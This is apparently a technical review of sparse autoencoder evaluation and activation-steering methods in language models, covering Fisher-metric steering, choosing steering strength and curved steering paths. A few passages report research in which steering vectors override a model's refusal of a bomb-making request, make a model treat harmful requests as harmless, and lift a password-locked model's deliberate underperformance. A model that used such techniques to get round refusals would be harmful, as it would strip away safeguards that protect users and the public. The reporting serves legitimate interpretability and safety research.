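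Another way to keep increases and decreases in loss from cancelling out is to average the absolute change in loss over texts. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use this average to derive an upper bound on the original model's expected loss from tests of the model running on SAE reconstructions. They consider the bound informative if it is below the loss of guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, and it was for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. That is an easy standard, since uniform guessing has a loss of about 15.6 bits per token with GPT-2's vocabulary.

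Their comparison of layers is more useful for judging SAEs. In Llama-3-8B, SAEs at later layers had smaller errors, and the rest of the model also amplified those errors less. A smaller rise in loss at a later layer may therefore be weak evidence of the SAE's quality. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found a much weaker pattern in GPT-2 small.

Even the average KL divergence can hide damage to a particular ability. On ordinary web text, Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAEs caused 1% to 2.6% less KL divergence than the matched SAEs trained on squared error alone. But on sentences with two names, where the model has to work out which person receives something, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the decoder-preserving SAEs than with the matched ones. The original model got 99.7% of these sentences right. Such sentences are rare in ordinary text, so errors on them barely affect an average.

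### Predicting what latents do together

Researchers who explain a behaviour with several latents usually need to know their joint effect. The decoder adds the latents' directions, but later layers can make their effects reinforce or cancel each other. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested how well the separate effects predict the joint one. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed different subsets from the activation, and measured a behaviour such as the model's preference between two possible answers. They then fitted an additive model, which gives each latent one fixed effect and sums these effects. Their additivity residual is the share of variance that this model can't explain.

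SAE latents describe the behaviour better than arbitrary directions do. In all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the additivity residual was lower for latents than for random rotations of the same 16 contributions. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the residual was 2% for the latents and 12% for the rotations.

Ma and colleagues also compared six SAEs at one layer of Gemma-3 1B, using 1,800 measurements for each of three behaviours. They recorded how often the additive model predicted the wrong direction of change, and how much worse the subset it selected was than the true best. The variance left unexplained by the SAE's reconstruction barely correlated with either error (rank correlations between −0.11 and 0.03). The additivity residual correlated more strongly (0.20 to 0.43).

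This failure of reconstruction error is less surprising than it seems, because the experiment adds the SAE's error back to the activation in every run. The error stays the same while the subsets change, so it can have little effect on the result. The additivity residual has an advantage because it measures how poorly the additive model fits, and both outcomes are consequences of a poor fit. The experiment does show that the effects of an SAE's latents may not add up even when its reconstruction error is small, so anyone who wants to combine latents has to test additivity separately.

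### Measures to report together

No single score covers all of these problems, but most of the useful scores can be computed from the same few runs of the model. The table lists a reasonable set.

| Measures | Problem they can reveal |
|---|---|
| L0 and the number of latents in use | A low error that comes from using more latents |
| Variance unexplained, with its exact definition and a separate value outside any dominant direction | A score that depends on one large component |
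| Length of the reconstruction relative to the original | Outputs that match only because normalisation rescales a short vector |
| Loss before and after the replacement, in nats | A loss recovered score that looks high because zeros do so much damage |
| Average KL divergence and its highest percentiles over tokens | Rises and falls in loss that cancel, or a few errors beyond the edge of a plateau |
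| KL divergence of covariance-matched random errors of the same length | Errors that are unusually harmful for their size |
| Error at later layers, and similarity of latents across random seeds | The same output from a different internal computation |
| Accuracy on a few specific tasks | Damage that is too rare to affect an average |

The measures inside the model matter most for SAEs trained on KL divergence, because a low KL then shows mainly that training succeeded. Braun and colleagues defend training on such a measure by arguing that a good explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible. That is a good reason to include KL in the loss, but their pure end-to-end SAEs show that KL alone isn't a sufficient test of the result.

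## Choosing a steering direction with few side effects

Ordinary steering adds a fixed vector to an activation and controls only the vector's length. Steps of the same length can differ by orders of magnitude in how much they disturb the output, depending on their direction, so two steps that change the intended concept by the same amount can have very different side effects. An alternative is to fix the change in the concept and choose the step that achieves it with the smallest predicted KL divergence.

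### The least disturbing step

The calculation needs a score for the concept, such as how much more likely the model is to output "runs" than "run". Let q be the gradient of this score with respect to the activation, so that a small step δ raises the score by about qᵀδ. Wang and colleagues score the final activation r with a linear probe β, as β · r. The gradient at an earlier layer is then q = Jᵀβ, where J is the Jacobian of r with respect to that layer's activation.

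The task is then to achieve qᵀδ = ρ, where ρ is the required change, with the smallest possible ½δᵀGδ. At the best step, the gradient of the cost, Gδ, must be parallel to q. Otherwise some sideways move would lower the cost without changing the score. Solving Gδ = νq for δ, and choosing the number ν to meet the requirement, gives

δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q),

with a predicted KL of ρ² / (2qᵀG⁻¹q). If G has no inverse, the pseudoinverse, which inverts only the nonzero eigenvalues, takes its place. If G were the identity matrix, the formula would give a step along q itself, which is the shortest step that meets the requirement.

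Suppose G is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1.

| | Euclidean step (along q) | Fisher step (along G⁻¹q) |
|---|---|---|
| δ | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.01, 0.99) |
| Length | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Change in score | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted KL | 12.6 | 0.495 |

The Fisher step is 40% longer but changes the output only about 1/25 as much, because nearly all of its change in score comes from the less sensitive coordinate. A KL of 12.6 nats is far too large for the local formula to be accurate, but with ρ = 0.1 both KLs are a hundred times smaller and their ratio is the same.

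No other q would give a larger saving with these sensitivities. Wang and colleagues prove that the saving is at most (κ + 1)²/(4κ), where κ is the condition number of G. Here that limit is 25.5. For q = (1, 0.1) the saving is only about twofold, and for q = (1, 0) the two steps are identical. An uneven G therefore helps only if q has components along both sensitive and insensitive directions.

A step along q also depends on the choice of coordinates. Stretching an axis of the residual stream lengthens displacements along it but shrinks gradients. G⁻¹q scales as a displacement does, so a step along it avoids this problem. Contrastive steering vectors avoid it too, because they are differences between activations, but they aren't constructed to favour directions to which the model's behaviour is insensitive.

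### Why G needs regularising

Some eigenvalues of G are so close to zero that the formula gives steps that are far too long. Suppose the activation in the example has a third entry with a sensitivity of 0.000001, and q = (1, 1, 0.01). The best step then goes 99 units along the third axis, for a predicted KL of only 0.005. A step that long would probably leave the activation plateau, and the KL prediction isn't valid outside it.

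The usual remedy is to replace G with G + αI, which also penalises the length of the step. With α = 1, the step in the example has a length of 0.98 and a predicted KL of 0.50. Wang and colleagues set α to the median positive eigenvalue of G, and Picozzi typically sets it to 1% of the largest. Both rules give α = 1 in the example. In GPT-2 small, however, the median is far below 1% of the largest eigenvalue, so Picozzi's rule gives a larger α and stays closer to ordinary steering.

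### Steering at the output layer

The predicted KL includes the change the user wants, so minimising it doesn't necessarily minimise the side effects. Suppose a model continues "He is my" with "father" (probability 0.45), "mother" (0.05), "brother" (0.27), "sister" (0.03) or "friend" (0.20). An ideal step toward female words would swap the probabilities within each pair and leave "friend" at 0.20. This would cause a KL of 1.41 nats, all of which comes from the intended change.

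The two aims coincide if every pair has the same odds, as in this example, where both pairs have odds of 9 to 1. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, prove that the KL then splits into two terms. One depends only on the odds within the pairs and on how much probability the pairs held at the start. The other is the off-target divergence, which measures changes in the total probability of each pair and in the probability of each unrelated word. Fixing the concept score fixes the first term, so the step that minimises the total KL also minimises the off-target divergence. Wang and colleagues extend the result to earlier layers for small steps. In a real model the odds differ between pairs, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

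Park and colleagues apply this idea right before the unembedding matrix, in a method they call dual steering. They change the final activation so that the average unembedding row w̄ moves in the direction of β, rather than adding multiples of β to the activation itself. A small step Δ in the activation changes w̄ by HΔ, so Δ must be proportional to H⁻¹β, which is the earlier formula with no layers in between. They recompute H after each small step. Their theorem covers changes of any size, but the regularised version they use follows the ideal path only approximately.

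Regularisation also matters because the ideal update can have no solution. This happens, for example, when the model gives nearly all the probability to "father" and "uncle", because H then reflects the difference between those two words but not between "father" and "mother". The regularised update first spreads the probability over more words, until H also reflects the difference between "father" and "mother".

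They tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, with concepts such as verb endings and English versus French, and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images to text. In one test, Gemma was given the prompt "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the probe direction to change the next word from "maintain" to "maintains" moved much of the probability to "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" to "maintains". When they steered "a photo of one cat" toward dogs in MetaCLIP-2, the top-ranked picture under the Euclidean method was, for a time, one of a cat and a dog together.

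The advantage was smaller when Park and colleagues built the probe from the difference between average final activations, the closest equivalent of an ordinary contrastive vector. Euclidean steering along this direction often kept the total probability of the word pairs steady and caused little off-target divergence, though the ranking of unrelated outputs could still shift a lot. The theorem also depends on what Park and colleagues call a stringent requirement, that the probe's score fully determines the concept's probability even far from the examples used to build the probe.

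Most steering takes place at earlier layers, where H alone isn't enough. Wang and colleagues tested H in place of G at these layers. For the same change in the concept, H caused 1.35 to 2.72 times as much off-target divergence as G in GPT-2 small and 1.41 to 3.56 times as much in Qwen3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, too few cases reached the targets for a firm comparison. In both 8B models, the step computed with H pointed in nearly the same direction as q, with a median cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.95. In GPT-2 small, H changed the direction more, but the resulting step was worse than one along q at three of four layers.

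### FishBack against ordinary steering

FishBack is the most direct test of the formula at the layers where people usually steer. Wang and colleagues used it to turn plain verb forms into the third person ("runs"), the progressive ("running") and the past tense ("ran"). They steered each context until the new forms had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the probability the model gave to the listed verb forms. They used bisection to hit each target exactly, and compared two methods only at targets both had reached. The table gives the median off-target divergence of each alternative divided by FishBack's. It covers all four layers tested in GPT-2 small, but only the early and middle layers of the 8B models.

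| Alternative | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd (difference between two prompts) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI (probe-based steering) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT (a trained intervention) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery (a fitted linear map) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| FishBack with a flat metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
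| Best of the five baselines in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

FishBack does better than every baseline, by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5 in GPT-2 small and 1.8 to 3.6 in the 8B models. Individual cases vary a lot, and Contrastive Activation Addition had less off-target divergence than FishBack in about 30% of cases in each model. The last row is a demanding comparison because it uses the best baseline for each prompt, which nobody knows in advance. FishBack still did better in about two thirds of those cases.

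The row for the flat metric isolates the contribution of G, since the rest of the procedure is the same. The ratio of 2.45 for Qwen3-8B is less certain than it looks because it describes a minority of cases. The flat version reached only 23% to 36% of the targets on that model, compared with 68% to 75% for FishBack.

All these savings are far below the theoretical limit, which is over ten million for the condition numbers reported for GPT-2 small. One reason may be that FishBack doesn't apply the regularised direction unchanged. It fixes the cosine similarity between the step and q at 0.3 in GPT-2 small and 0.5 in the 8B models, and uses G only to choose the part perpendicular to q. This guarantees progress toward the target. But in the 8B models, the regularised direction had a median cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.87 with q, so the steps turned further away from q than the formula requires.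 In the two-entry example, the best step has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with q. Turning it further, to 0.5, raises the predicted KL from 0.495 to 7.6, which loses most of the saving. The regularised direction might therefore produce larger savings than those in the table if it were applied unchanged.

The measure of side effects is also narrow. Wang and colleagues remove the listed verb forms from the distribution, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and compute the KL divergence between the distributions before and after steering. If steering moved half of the verbs' probability to other words in proportion to their existing probabilities, this measure would be zero. It would also miss a shift from "runs" to "walks". In the contexts they selected, the verb forms held at least 70% of the probability, so the measure covers at most 30%. This contradicts their argument that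 the measure captures most of the off-target change because the verb forms hold little of the probability. Park and colleagues also tracked the total probability of the pairs, which would reveal a shift of probability to other words.

### The deepest layers

FishBack's advantage over the flat metric was no longer significant three quarters of the way through the 8B models. When each concept and each alternative is counted separately, only 1 of 18 comparisons at that depth was significant in Llama-3-8B and 2 of 18 in Qwen3-8B.

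Wang and colleagues attribute this to G being more even across directions in deeper layers. Its condition number fell by a factor of 3 in Llama-3-8B and 40 in Qwen3-8B from the earliest layer tested to the deepest, which lowers the limit on the possible saving. The remaining advantage was larger where q lay mainly in sensitive directions, with rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.62.

The condition number is a weak explanation, though. Even at the deepest layers it was about 3,000 to 4,000, which allows savings of more than 700-fold, so this limit can hardly have constrained the savings. In Llama-3-8B it was almost the same at layer 16 (4,000) as at layer 24 (3,900), yet 10 of 18 comparisons were significant at layer 16 and only 1 at layer 24. How q is spread over sensitive and insensitive directions could still matter. But in GPT-2 small the advantage was most consistent at the deepest layer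 tested, and the correlation there was negative, which Wang and colleagues don't explain.

Picozzi also found that the advantage was smaller in layers closer to the output in Pythia-410M, so the trend may be real in some models. Its cause is unclear.

### Predicting the saving and reusing a step

Picozzi predicts how much using G will reduce side effects by comparing a ratio between directions. For any direction u, the predicted side effect per squared unit of change in the score is uᵀGu/(qᵀu)², omitting a factor of one half that cancels in comparisons. In the two-entry example, this ratio is 25.25 for q and 0.99 for G⁻¹q, which gives the 25-fold reduction. As the steps grow, these predictions start to overestimate the reduction.

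Larger changes require many small steps, with q and G recomputed after each. Picozzi followed such paths on 216 prompts until the log-odds of one continuation over another had risen by 0.05 to 0.4 nats. The Fisher paths accumulated 11 to 127 times less KL than the Euclidean ones. These totals sum the KL divergences between successive steps, which is not the same as the KL divergence between the first and last predictions. The changes were also modest, since a rise of 0.4 nats takes a probability from 50% to only 60%. FishBack's targets went up to 90%, which may partly explain why its reductions were so much smaller.

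Picozzi steered two instruction-tuned models with under 2 billion parameters against sycophancy, toward true statements about capital cities, and toward a writing style. For the same average change in behaviour, the Fisher steps caused 8 to 74 times less off-target divergence for sycophancy, 30 to 190 times less for capitals, and 4 to 550 times less for style.

Recomputing the step for each prompt is often impractical, so Picozzi also built steps that work on many prompts. Each step is proportional to (Ḡ + αI)⁻¹q̄, where q̄ is the average of q over four donor prompts that show the desired change, and Ḡ is the average of G over four reference prompts whose predictions should stay the same. Picozzi then added the step, unchanged, to the last token's activation on eight new prompts.

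The step moved the new prompts in the intended direction, on average, in all 24 combinations of four models, two objectives and three strengths. For the same change on the donor prompts, it caused about a third to a sixth as much KL over the reference continuations as a Euclidean step. It also caused at most half as much as a Fisher step that used G from the donor prompts, so the reduction depends on measuring sensitivity on the prompts one wants to protect.

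Picozzi used new prompts to test whether the desired change carries over, but not whether the protection does. Picozzi measured the KL on continuations of the same four reference prompts that went into Ḡ. A direction that hardly affects those four could still disturb others, and four prompts are a small sample of what a deployed model has to do. The largest change requested on the donor prompts was 0.2 nats, which would raise a probability of 50% to 55%.

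In a related test, Picozzi edited single facts in GPT-2, calculating each edit on one prompt and reusing it on other prompts about the same fact. Across 30 edits with the same shift toward the new answer, the Euclidean version caused on average 10.6 times as much KL divergence among the other tokens.

### A penalty over whole responses

Entesari and colleagues use the Fisher matrix as a penalty, so no one has to fix the size of the change in advance. Their method, MISVO, adds a separate vector u_t before the unembedding matrix at each position t of the response. It searches for vectors that maximise

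expected reward − λ · ½ Σ u_tᵀ H̄_t u_t,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and H̄_t is the average of H at position t over responses from the unsteered model. At each round, MISVO generates a batch of responses, scores them, and shifts the vectors toward the tokens of the better ones. It repeats the whole search for every prompt and returns the best response found.

The tests used four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. A separate reward model scored answers to open-ended questions, and unit tests scored programs. Each method could generate the same number of responses, from 256 to 1,024 per prompt. MISVO had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, although in one of the six, Llama-3-8B on programs, it tied with picking the best of many unsteered responses.

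Entesari and colleagues also measured how much steering changed the smallest model's predictions on 100 open-ended prompts. AISP in the table is an earlier method that samples random steering vectors and weights them by reward.

| Method | Reward | Total length of the vectors | KL (nats per response) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO (Fisher penalty) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162 |
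| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 304 |
| Best of 256 unsteered responses | 8.89 | – | – |
| Penalty on the KL itself | 8.49 | 459 | 120 |
| Penalty on squared length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |

The Fisher penalty raised the reward and cut the KL by a factor of 3.4 compared with no penalty. The vectors' squared length fell only by half, so the rest of the KL reduction probably came from better directions.

The comparison with the length penalty is less favourable to MISVO. The length penalty gave by far the lowest KL, but also the lowest reward. MISVO's vectors had about 50 times the squared length and KL, so the two sets of vectors disturbed the predictions about equally per unit of squared length. The length penalty may have been too strong. Showing that Fisher weighting gives more reward for the same KL would require varying the strength of both penalties and comparing the rewards at equal KL. Entesari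 and colleagues note that their results don't establish a trade-off curve between reward and KL.

Even MISVO's KL of 47.5 nats isn't small, because responses have at most 512 tokens, which makes it at least 0.09 nats per token. The measurement also uses texts written by the unsteered model, so it misses any effects that appear only in texts the model wouldn't have written without steering. On the open-ended questions, the same reward model guided the search and scored the result, so some of the gain could come from exploiting the reward model's flaws.

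### Limits of minimum disturbance

Wang and colleagues' proof that the flat metric never gives a lower predicted KL covers every concept, but only for small steps. Experiments are needed to test larger steps, so the proof doesn't support their argument that three verb endings are enough. Verb endings are also unusually convenient because they come in pairs of single tokens, which makes the intended changes clear. Refusal and honesty have no such list of pairs, and they may show only over several sentences. Picozzi's objectives are closer to what people want from steering, but they are still preferences between prepared continuations in small models.

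Computation is also a practical obstacle. For the 8B models, FishBack's initial calculation takes about as much work as 280 passes through the later layers, and each of its 30 steps adds about two more passes, all to steer a single next-token prediction. A contrastive vector needs one calculation in advance and then adds almost no computation per token. Reusable steps like Picozzi's avoid most of the extra work, but they are not adjusted to each prompt.

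Next-token KL can also be a poor measure of harm in a long response. Suppose steering raises the probability of a harmful token from 0.01% to 1% at every position. The KL is only about 0.0095 nats per token, but over 500 tokens the chance of producing that token at least once rises from 5% to 99%. A method that minimises next-token KL would select this change over a shift between two equally good synonyms, from 50% each to 90% and 10%, because the synonym shift has a KL of 0.51 nats.

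The choice of q also creates a risk, because minimising the disturbance favours whatever part of q affects the output least, and that part may have nothing to do with the concept. For example, Fadnavis and colleagues trained a date probe that used directions the model's answers hardly depended on. If q came from such a probe, the Fisher step could raise the probe's score while leaving the model's behaviour almost unchanged. FishBack reduces this risk by starting from a probe at the final layer and measuring progress with the model's actual probabilities.

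Finally, users sometimes want steering to change the output a lot. Steering a model toward French should change nearly every later word, and steering it toward refusing a request should change the whole response. Penalising every change on such a prompt works against the purpose of steering. Averaging G over separate reference prompts, as Picozzi does, suits these cases better because it protects the predictions that should stay the same without penalising the changes the user wants.

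## Choosing how far to steer

Even with a well-chosen direction, the right steering strength differs between inputs. A weak step can leave the activation on its plateau, where the output barely changes. A stronger step brings out the intended behaviour, and an even stronger one turns the text into nonsense. The same step can have any of these effects, depending on the input. Suppose a steering vector makes a model continue English texts in French, and we apply it at strength 8 to three invented inputs.

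| Input | French starts at | Text breaks down at | Result at strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A menu with several French dishes | 2 | 7 | Incoherent |
| A news report | 6 | 12 | French |
| An English legal contract | 12 | 20 | Still English |

A strength of 6.5 would work for the menu and the news report, but no single strength works for the contract too, because the menu breaks down at a lower strength than the contract needs to turn French.

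### Why thresholds differ

Part of the difference comes from how likely the behaviour was before steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the log-odds of a behaviour as

b + γN^(1−α) + am,

where b is the starting value, N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt, and m is the steering strength. Each unit of steering adds the same amount a, whatever the input. If the three texts start at log-odds of −1, −3 and −6, and a is 0.5, French becomes more likely than not at strengths of 2, 6 and 12.

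They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by asking whether it would make statements typical of a character such as a psychopath. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier answers in character. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities. Because the effects of earlier answers and steering add up, a strength that does little in a short conversation can make the model answer in character in a longer one.

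This formula has no plateau. The log-odds move from the first unit of steering, and the probability curve looks flat at either end only because changes in log-odds barely move the probability there. Log-odds of −6 and −5, for example, both give probabilities near zero. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many questions. If each question had a sharp threshold at a different strength, the average would still be a smooth curve, so the good fit doesn't rule out plateaus on single inputs. The formula also fails at large strengths, where the effect stops growing steadily.

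### What happens when a step is too large

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses overshooting in a simplified model where each unit of steering adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. As the strength increases, most tokens related to the concept first gain probability and then lose it. Suppose each unit of a joy vector adds 1 to the logit of "happy" and 2 to that of "ecstatic", and these words start at 9% and 1%. "Happy" rises to 32% at a strength of 2.25, but by strength 5 it has fallen to 6% and "ecstatic" has 94%. If "ecstatic" had started at 0.01%, "happy" would have peaked at a strength of about 4.6. The starting probabilities depend on the prompt, so the best strength does too, even in this simple model.

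In a real transformer, if the steering vector is much longer than the activation it is added to, normalisation produces nearly the same vector for every prompt, so the output no longer depends on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for steering at every position, and their results on eleven models are consistent with the proof. When they steered toward "evil" at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "horrifying" and "murderous". In some models and layers, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens at intermediate strengths.

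The loss on ordinary text rose with the square of the strength at first and then levelled off. In the simplified model, the coefficient of the squared term is half the variance of the logit changes, averaged over contexts. This is the same local KL formula as before, and it gives the rise in loss here because the simplified model has learned the true probabilities exactly.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest strength at which the output is still coherent, then searching below it for the strongest effect within a set limit on the loss. This narrows the search but still gives one strength for all inputs.

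### Steering into a basin

We can choose the steering strength for each input by looking at how the next few layers respond. Finlayson and colleagues looked for basins in Llama 3 8B Instruct along a refusal direction built from harmful and harmless requests. They measured basins by how little the layers' output moves as the input to those layers turns.

When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", the activations of its answer lay in one basin, and many had a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. When it refused to answer "How do I poison someone?", the activations lay in the basin on the refusal side. The researchers then asked about the sky again and moved only the activation of the response's first token into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the unsteered activations of the following tokens also fell in the refusal basin.

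Steering usually applies a weaker push at every position, but one position can be enough because later tokens attend to the changed activation, and because the first words of a refusal make the rest of it likely. Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated this on a single question, and Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found a similar pattern across four models and five tasks. They steered only a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. Steering even a single token often kept much of the control that steering every token gives, and did less damage to the model's general abilities. It also worked when the target was the format of a final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. The strength of steering therefore depends partly on the number of positions steered, so a vector tuned for every position may be too weak for one.

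To test whether landing in a basin matters, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. Their method chooses the strength as follows:

1. It measures the response of the layers along the steering direction and finds the basin that contains the original activation.
2. If there is another basin in the steering direction, it sets the strength so that the activation lands at the point of lowest response, up to a maximum strength.
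3. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, it doesn't steer, since the model is often already writing Chinese.
4. If there is no other basin either way, it uses a fixed strength tuned in advance. This happened in less than 0.5% of cases.

The table gives the percentage of most likely next tokens that were Chinese or clearly not Chinese. The rest, such as punctuation, could belong to either language. Each test used 10,000 tokens, and the researchers tuned the fixed strength on another 1,000 from Wikipedia.

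| Strength | Not Chinese: Wikipedia | Not Chinese: other web text | Chinese: Wikipedia | Chinese: other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2 | 18.7 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.2 | 8.2 | 68.1 | 74.8 |
| Chosen by basin | 10.6 | 6.6 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Best strength for each input | 4.4 | 3.9 | 79.1 | 82.4 |

On other web text, choosing by basin gave 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens (1.6 percentage points) and 4% more Chinese tokens (3.1 points) than the tuned fixed strength. On Wikipedia, the relative changes were only about 6% and 1.5%. The last row shows the limit, found by trying many strengths on each input and keeping the one that best avoids non-Chinese tokens. Choosing by basin closed about two fifths of the gap between the tuned strength and this limit on other web text, and about a tenth on Wikipedia.

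The gains support the idea that basins matter for steering, but the bottom of a basin is often not the best target. The test also counts any Chinese character as a success, whether or not it makes sense in context, so it can't detect an overshoot into incoherent Chinese. And for every activation it steers, the method runs several layers at many points along the path, whereas a fixed strength needs no extra computation.

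Examples of the desired behaviour can also guide how strongly to steer. The method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) steers less when an activation already points toward that behaviour. It also weakens or switches off steering when the activation is unlike the examples it was built from. Without this second rule, an unfamiliar activation that pointed the wrong way would be steered strongly on little evidence. These rules take less work than measuring basins, but they depend on how activations are distributed and not on where the model's response changes.

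### Fixing the length and searching for a direction

Steering usually starts from a known behaviour. MELBO, short for mechanistically eliciting latent behaviours, starts from a length. Introduced in 2024, it searches for the vector θ of a given length R that most changes the activations at a later layer:

maximise Σ ‖z(θ) − z(0)‖² subject to ‖θ‖ = R,

where z(θ) is the later activation with θ added at an early layer, and the sum runs over tokens. The search needs no labels and can use a single prompt.

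One test used a prompt asking how to make a bomb, which Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses to explain. Of 32 perpendicular vectors, most only changed the wording of the refusal. Four overrode it, two of them by making the model respond as if the question were part of a game. The vector that made the model bring up Minecraft had a similar effect on other prompts. Asked how to tame a cat, the steered model explained how to do it in Minecraft. It also gave the wrong food for taming a wolf in the game, although the unsteered model gave the right one. Subtracting one of the other vectors made the model refuse harmless requests.

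If the vector's length R is too small, even the best vector does nothing of interest, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most prompts, some lengths in between changed the content of the text but kept it fluent. Random vectors of the same length mostly just reworded the answer, and MELBO reports the impression that no length made them useful. This fits the picture of plateaus, since a random vector long enough to leave the plateau may also be long enough to damage the text.

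Deep causal transcoding, a follow-up from the same year, finds many vectors at once. It approximates the response of about ten layers to a vector of length R by

Δ(Rθ) ≈ Σ αᵢ (exp(vᵢ · θ) − 1) uᵢ,

where θ now has length one. Each vᵢ is a candidate steering vector, and uᵢ is the direction in which it changes the later activation. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the method can find 512 such vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds.

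A simpler version replaces the exponential with a linear function, so it returns the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian, the directions in which a very small step moves the later activation furthest. These vectors were worse than the exponential version's at making a model comply with harmful requests it hadn't seen during the search. The directions most sensitive to tiny steps are therefore not necessarily the best for steering, which takes larger steps.

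To choose R, the method increases the length of random vectors until the layers' actual response differs from the response the Jacobian predicts by a preset total squared difference. R is the length at which the linear approximation starts to fail noticeably. If R were much smaller, the Jacobian would dominate the fit, and the method could reliably separate only perpendicular directions. If R were much larger, the fit would depend on higher-order terms that are probably noisy. The same preset value worked for several models of around 7 billion parameters.

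The method uses this R for every vector it finds, assuming that the response becomes nonlinear at about the same length in all important directions. That is doubtful, since Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that directions can differ 70-fold in sensitivity. R is also the same for all inputs, so calibrating it doesn't solve the problem of the menu and the contract.

Both methods show that a strong internal response can lead to behaviour that nobody specified in advance. In a model trained to do badly at maths unless the prompt contained a password, the best vector raised accuracy from 3% to 23% without the password. But a strong response can also be uninteresting, as with the many reworded refusals. It also doesn't identify a unique feature, since deep causal transcoding found more than 200 linearly independent vectors that made a chat model treat harmful requests as harmless. Some of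 these vectors may push activations to values that no text would produce, in which case they show what the model can be made to do but not how it normally works.

### Following a curve

A straight path can miss the activations that lie between its endpoints. Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where no day lies. The midpoint of the path along the circle lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. This path is longer (2.69 rather than 1.95), but it stays among activations that the model produces.

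In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested such paths in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and moved an activation along it in 50 steps. The model's answer passed through the days in order. When they moved the activation along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. In some of their tests, unrelated tokens together had more probability near its midpoint than any single answer.

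They also fitted a curve to the model's normal output distributions and measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it. In a further test, they chose a path along this output curve and searched for the activations that would produce it. The last two columns of the table compare the optimised path and the straight line with the curve through the natural activations. An R² of 1 would mean an exact match.

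| Task | Output deviation, straight path | Output deviation, curved path | R², optimised path | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curved path reduced the deviation by an average factor of 2.8. Both paths begin and end at the same activations, so the curve's advantage is in the intermediate steps. It helps when half the steering strength should produce half the change, but it helps little if someone only wants to change Monday to Thursday.

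The smooth transitions also fit the idea that later layers pull stray activations back toward a surface of natural ones. This evidence is weak because the researchers steered at layer 28 of 32, where few layers remain to correct the activations, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts, which can hide sharp thresholds.

Refusal and honesty have no known order, unlike weekdays and ages. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) needs only examples with and without a behaviour. It maps activations into a new space using products of their coordinates (polynomial kernel PCA), takes a straight step there, and maps the result back. It then restores the part of the original activation that the mapping dropped. The step is curved in activation space, and the length of that curved step varies between inputs even when the nominal strength is fixed.

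They compared this with ordinary steering on two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The first four rows of the table show the rise in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points, and the rest show the rise in a judge model's score out of 100.

| Behaviour | Phi: straight | Phi: curved | Llama: straight | Llama: curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
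| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The curved method did better in seven of eight multiple-choice comparisons, but in only three of eight for open-ended writing, with one tie. That is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. The scores measure only how far the behaviour moved, and the comparisons don't control for damage to the rest of the text, so a higher score may partly reflect stronger steering.

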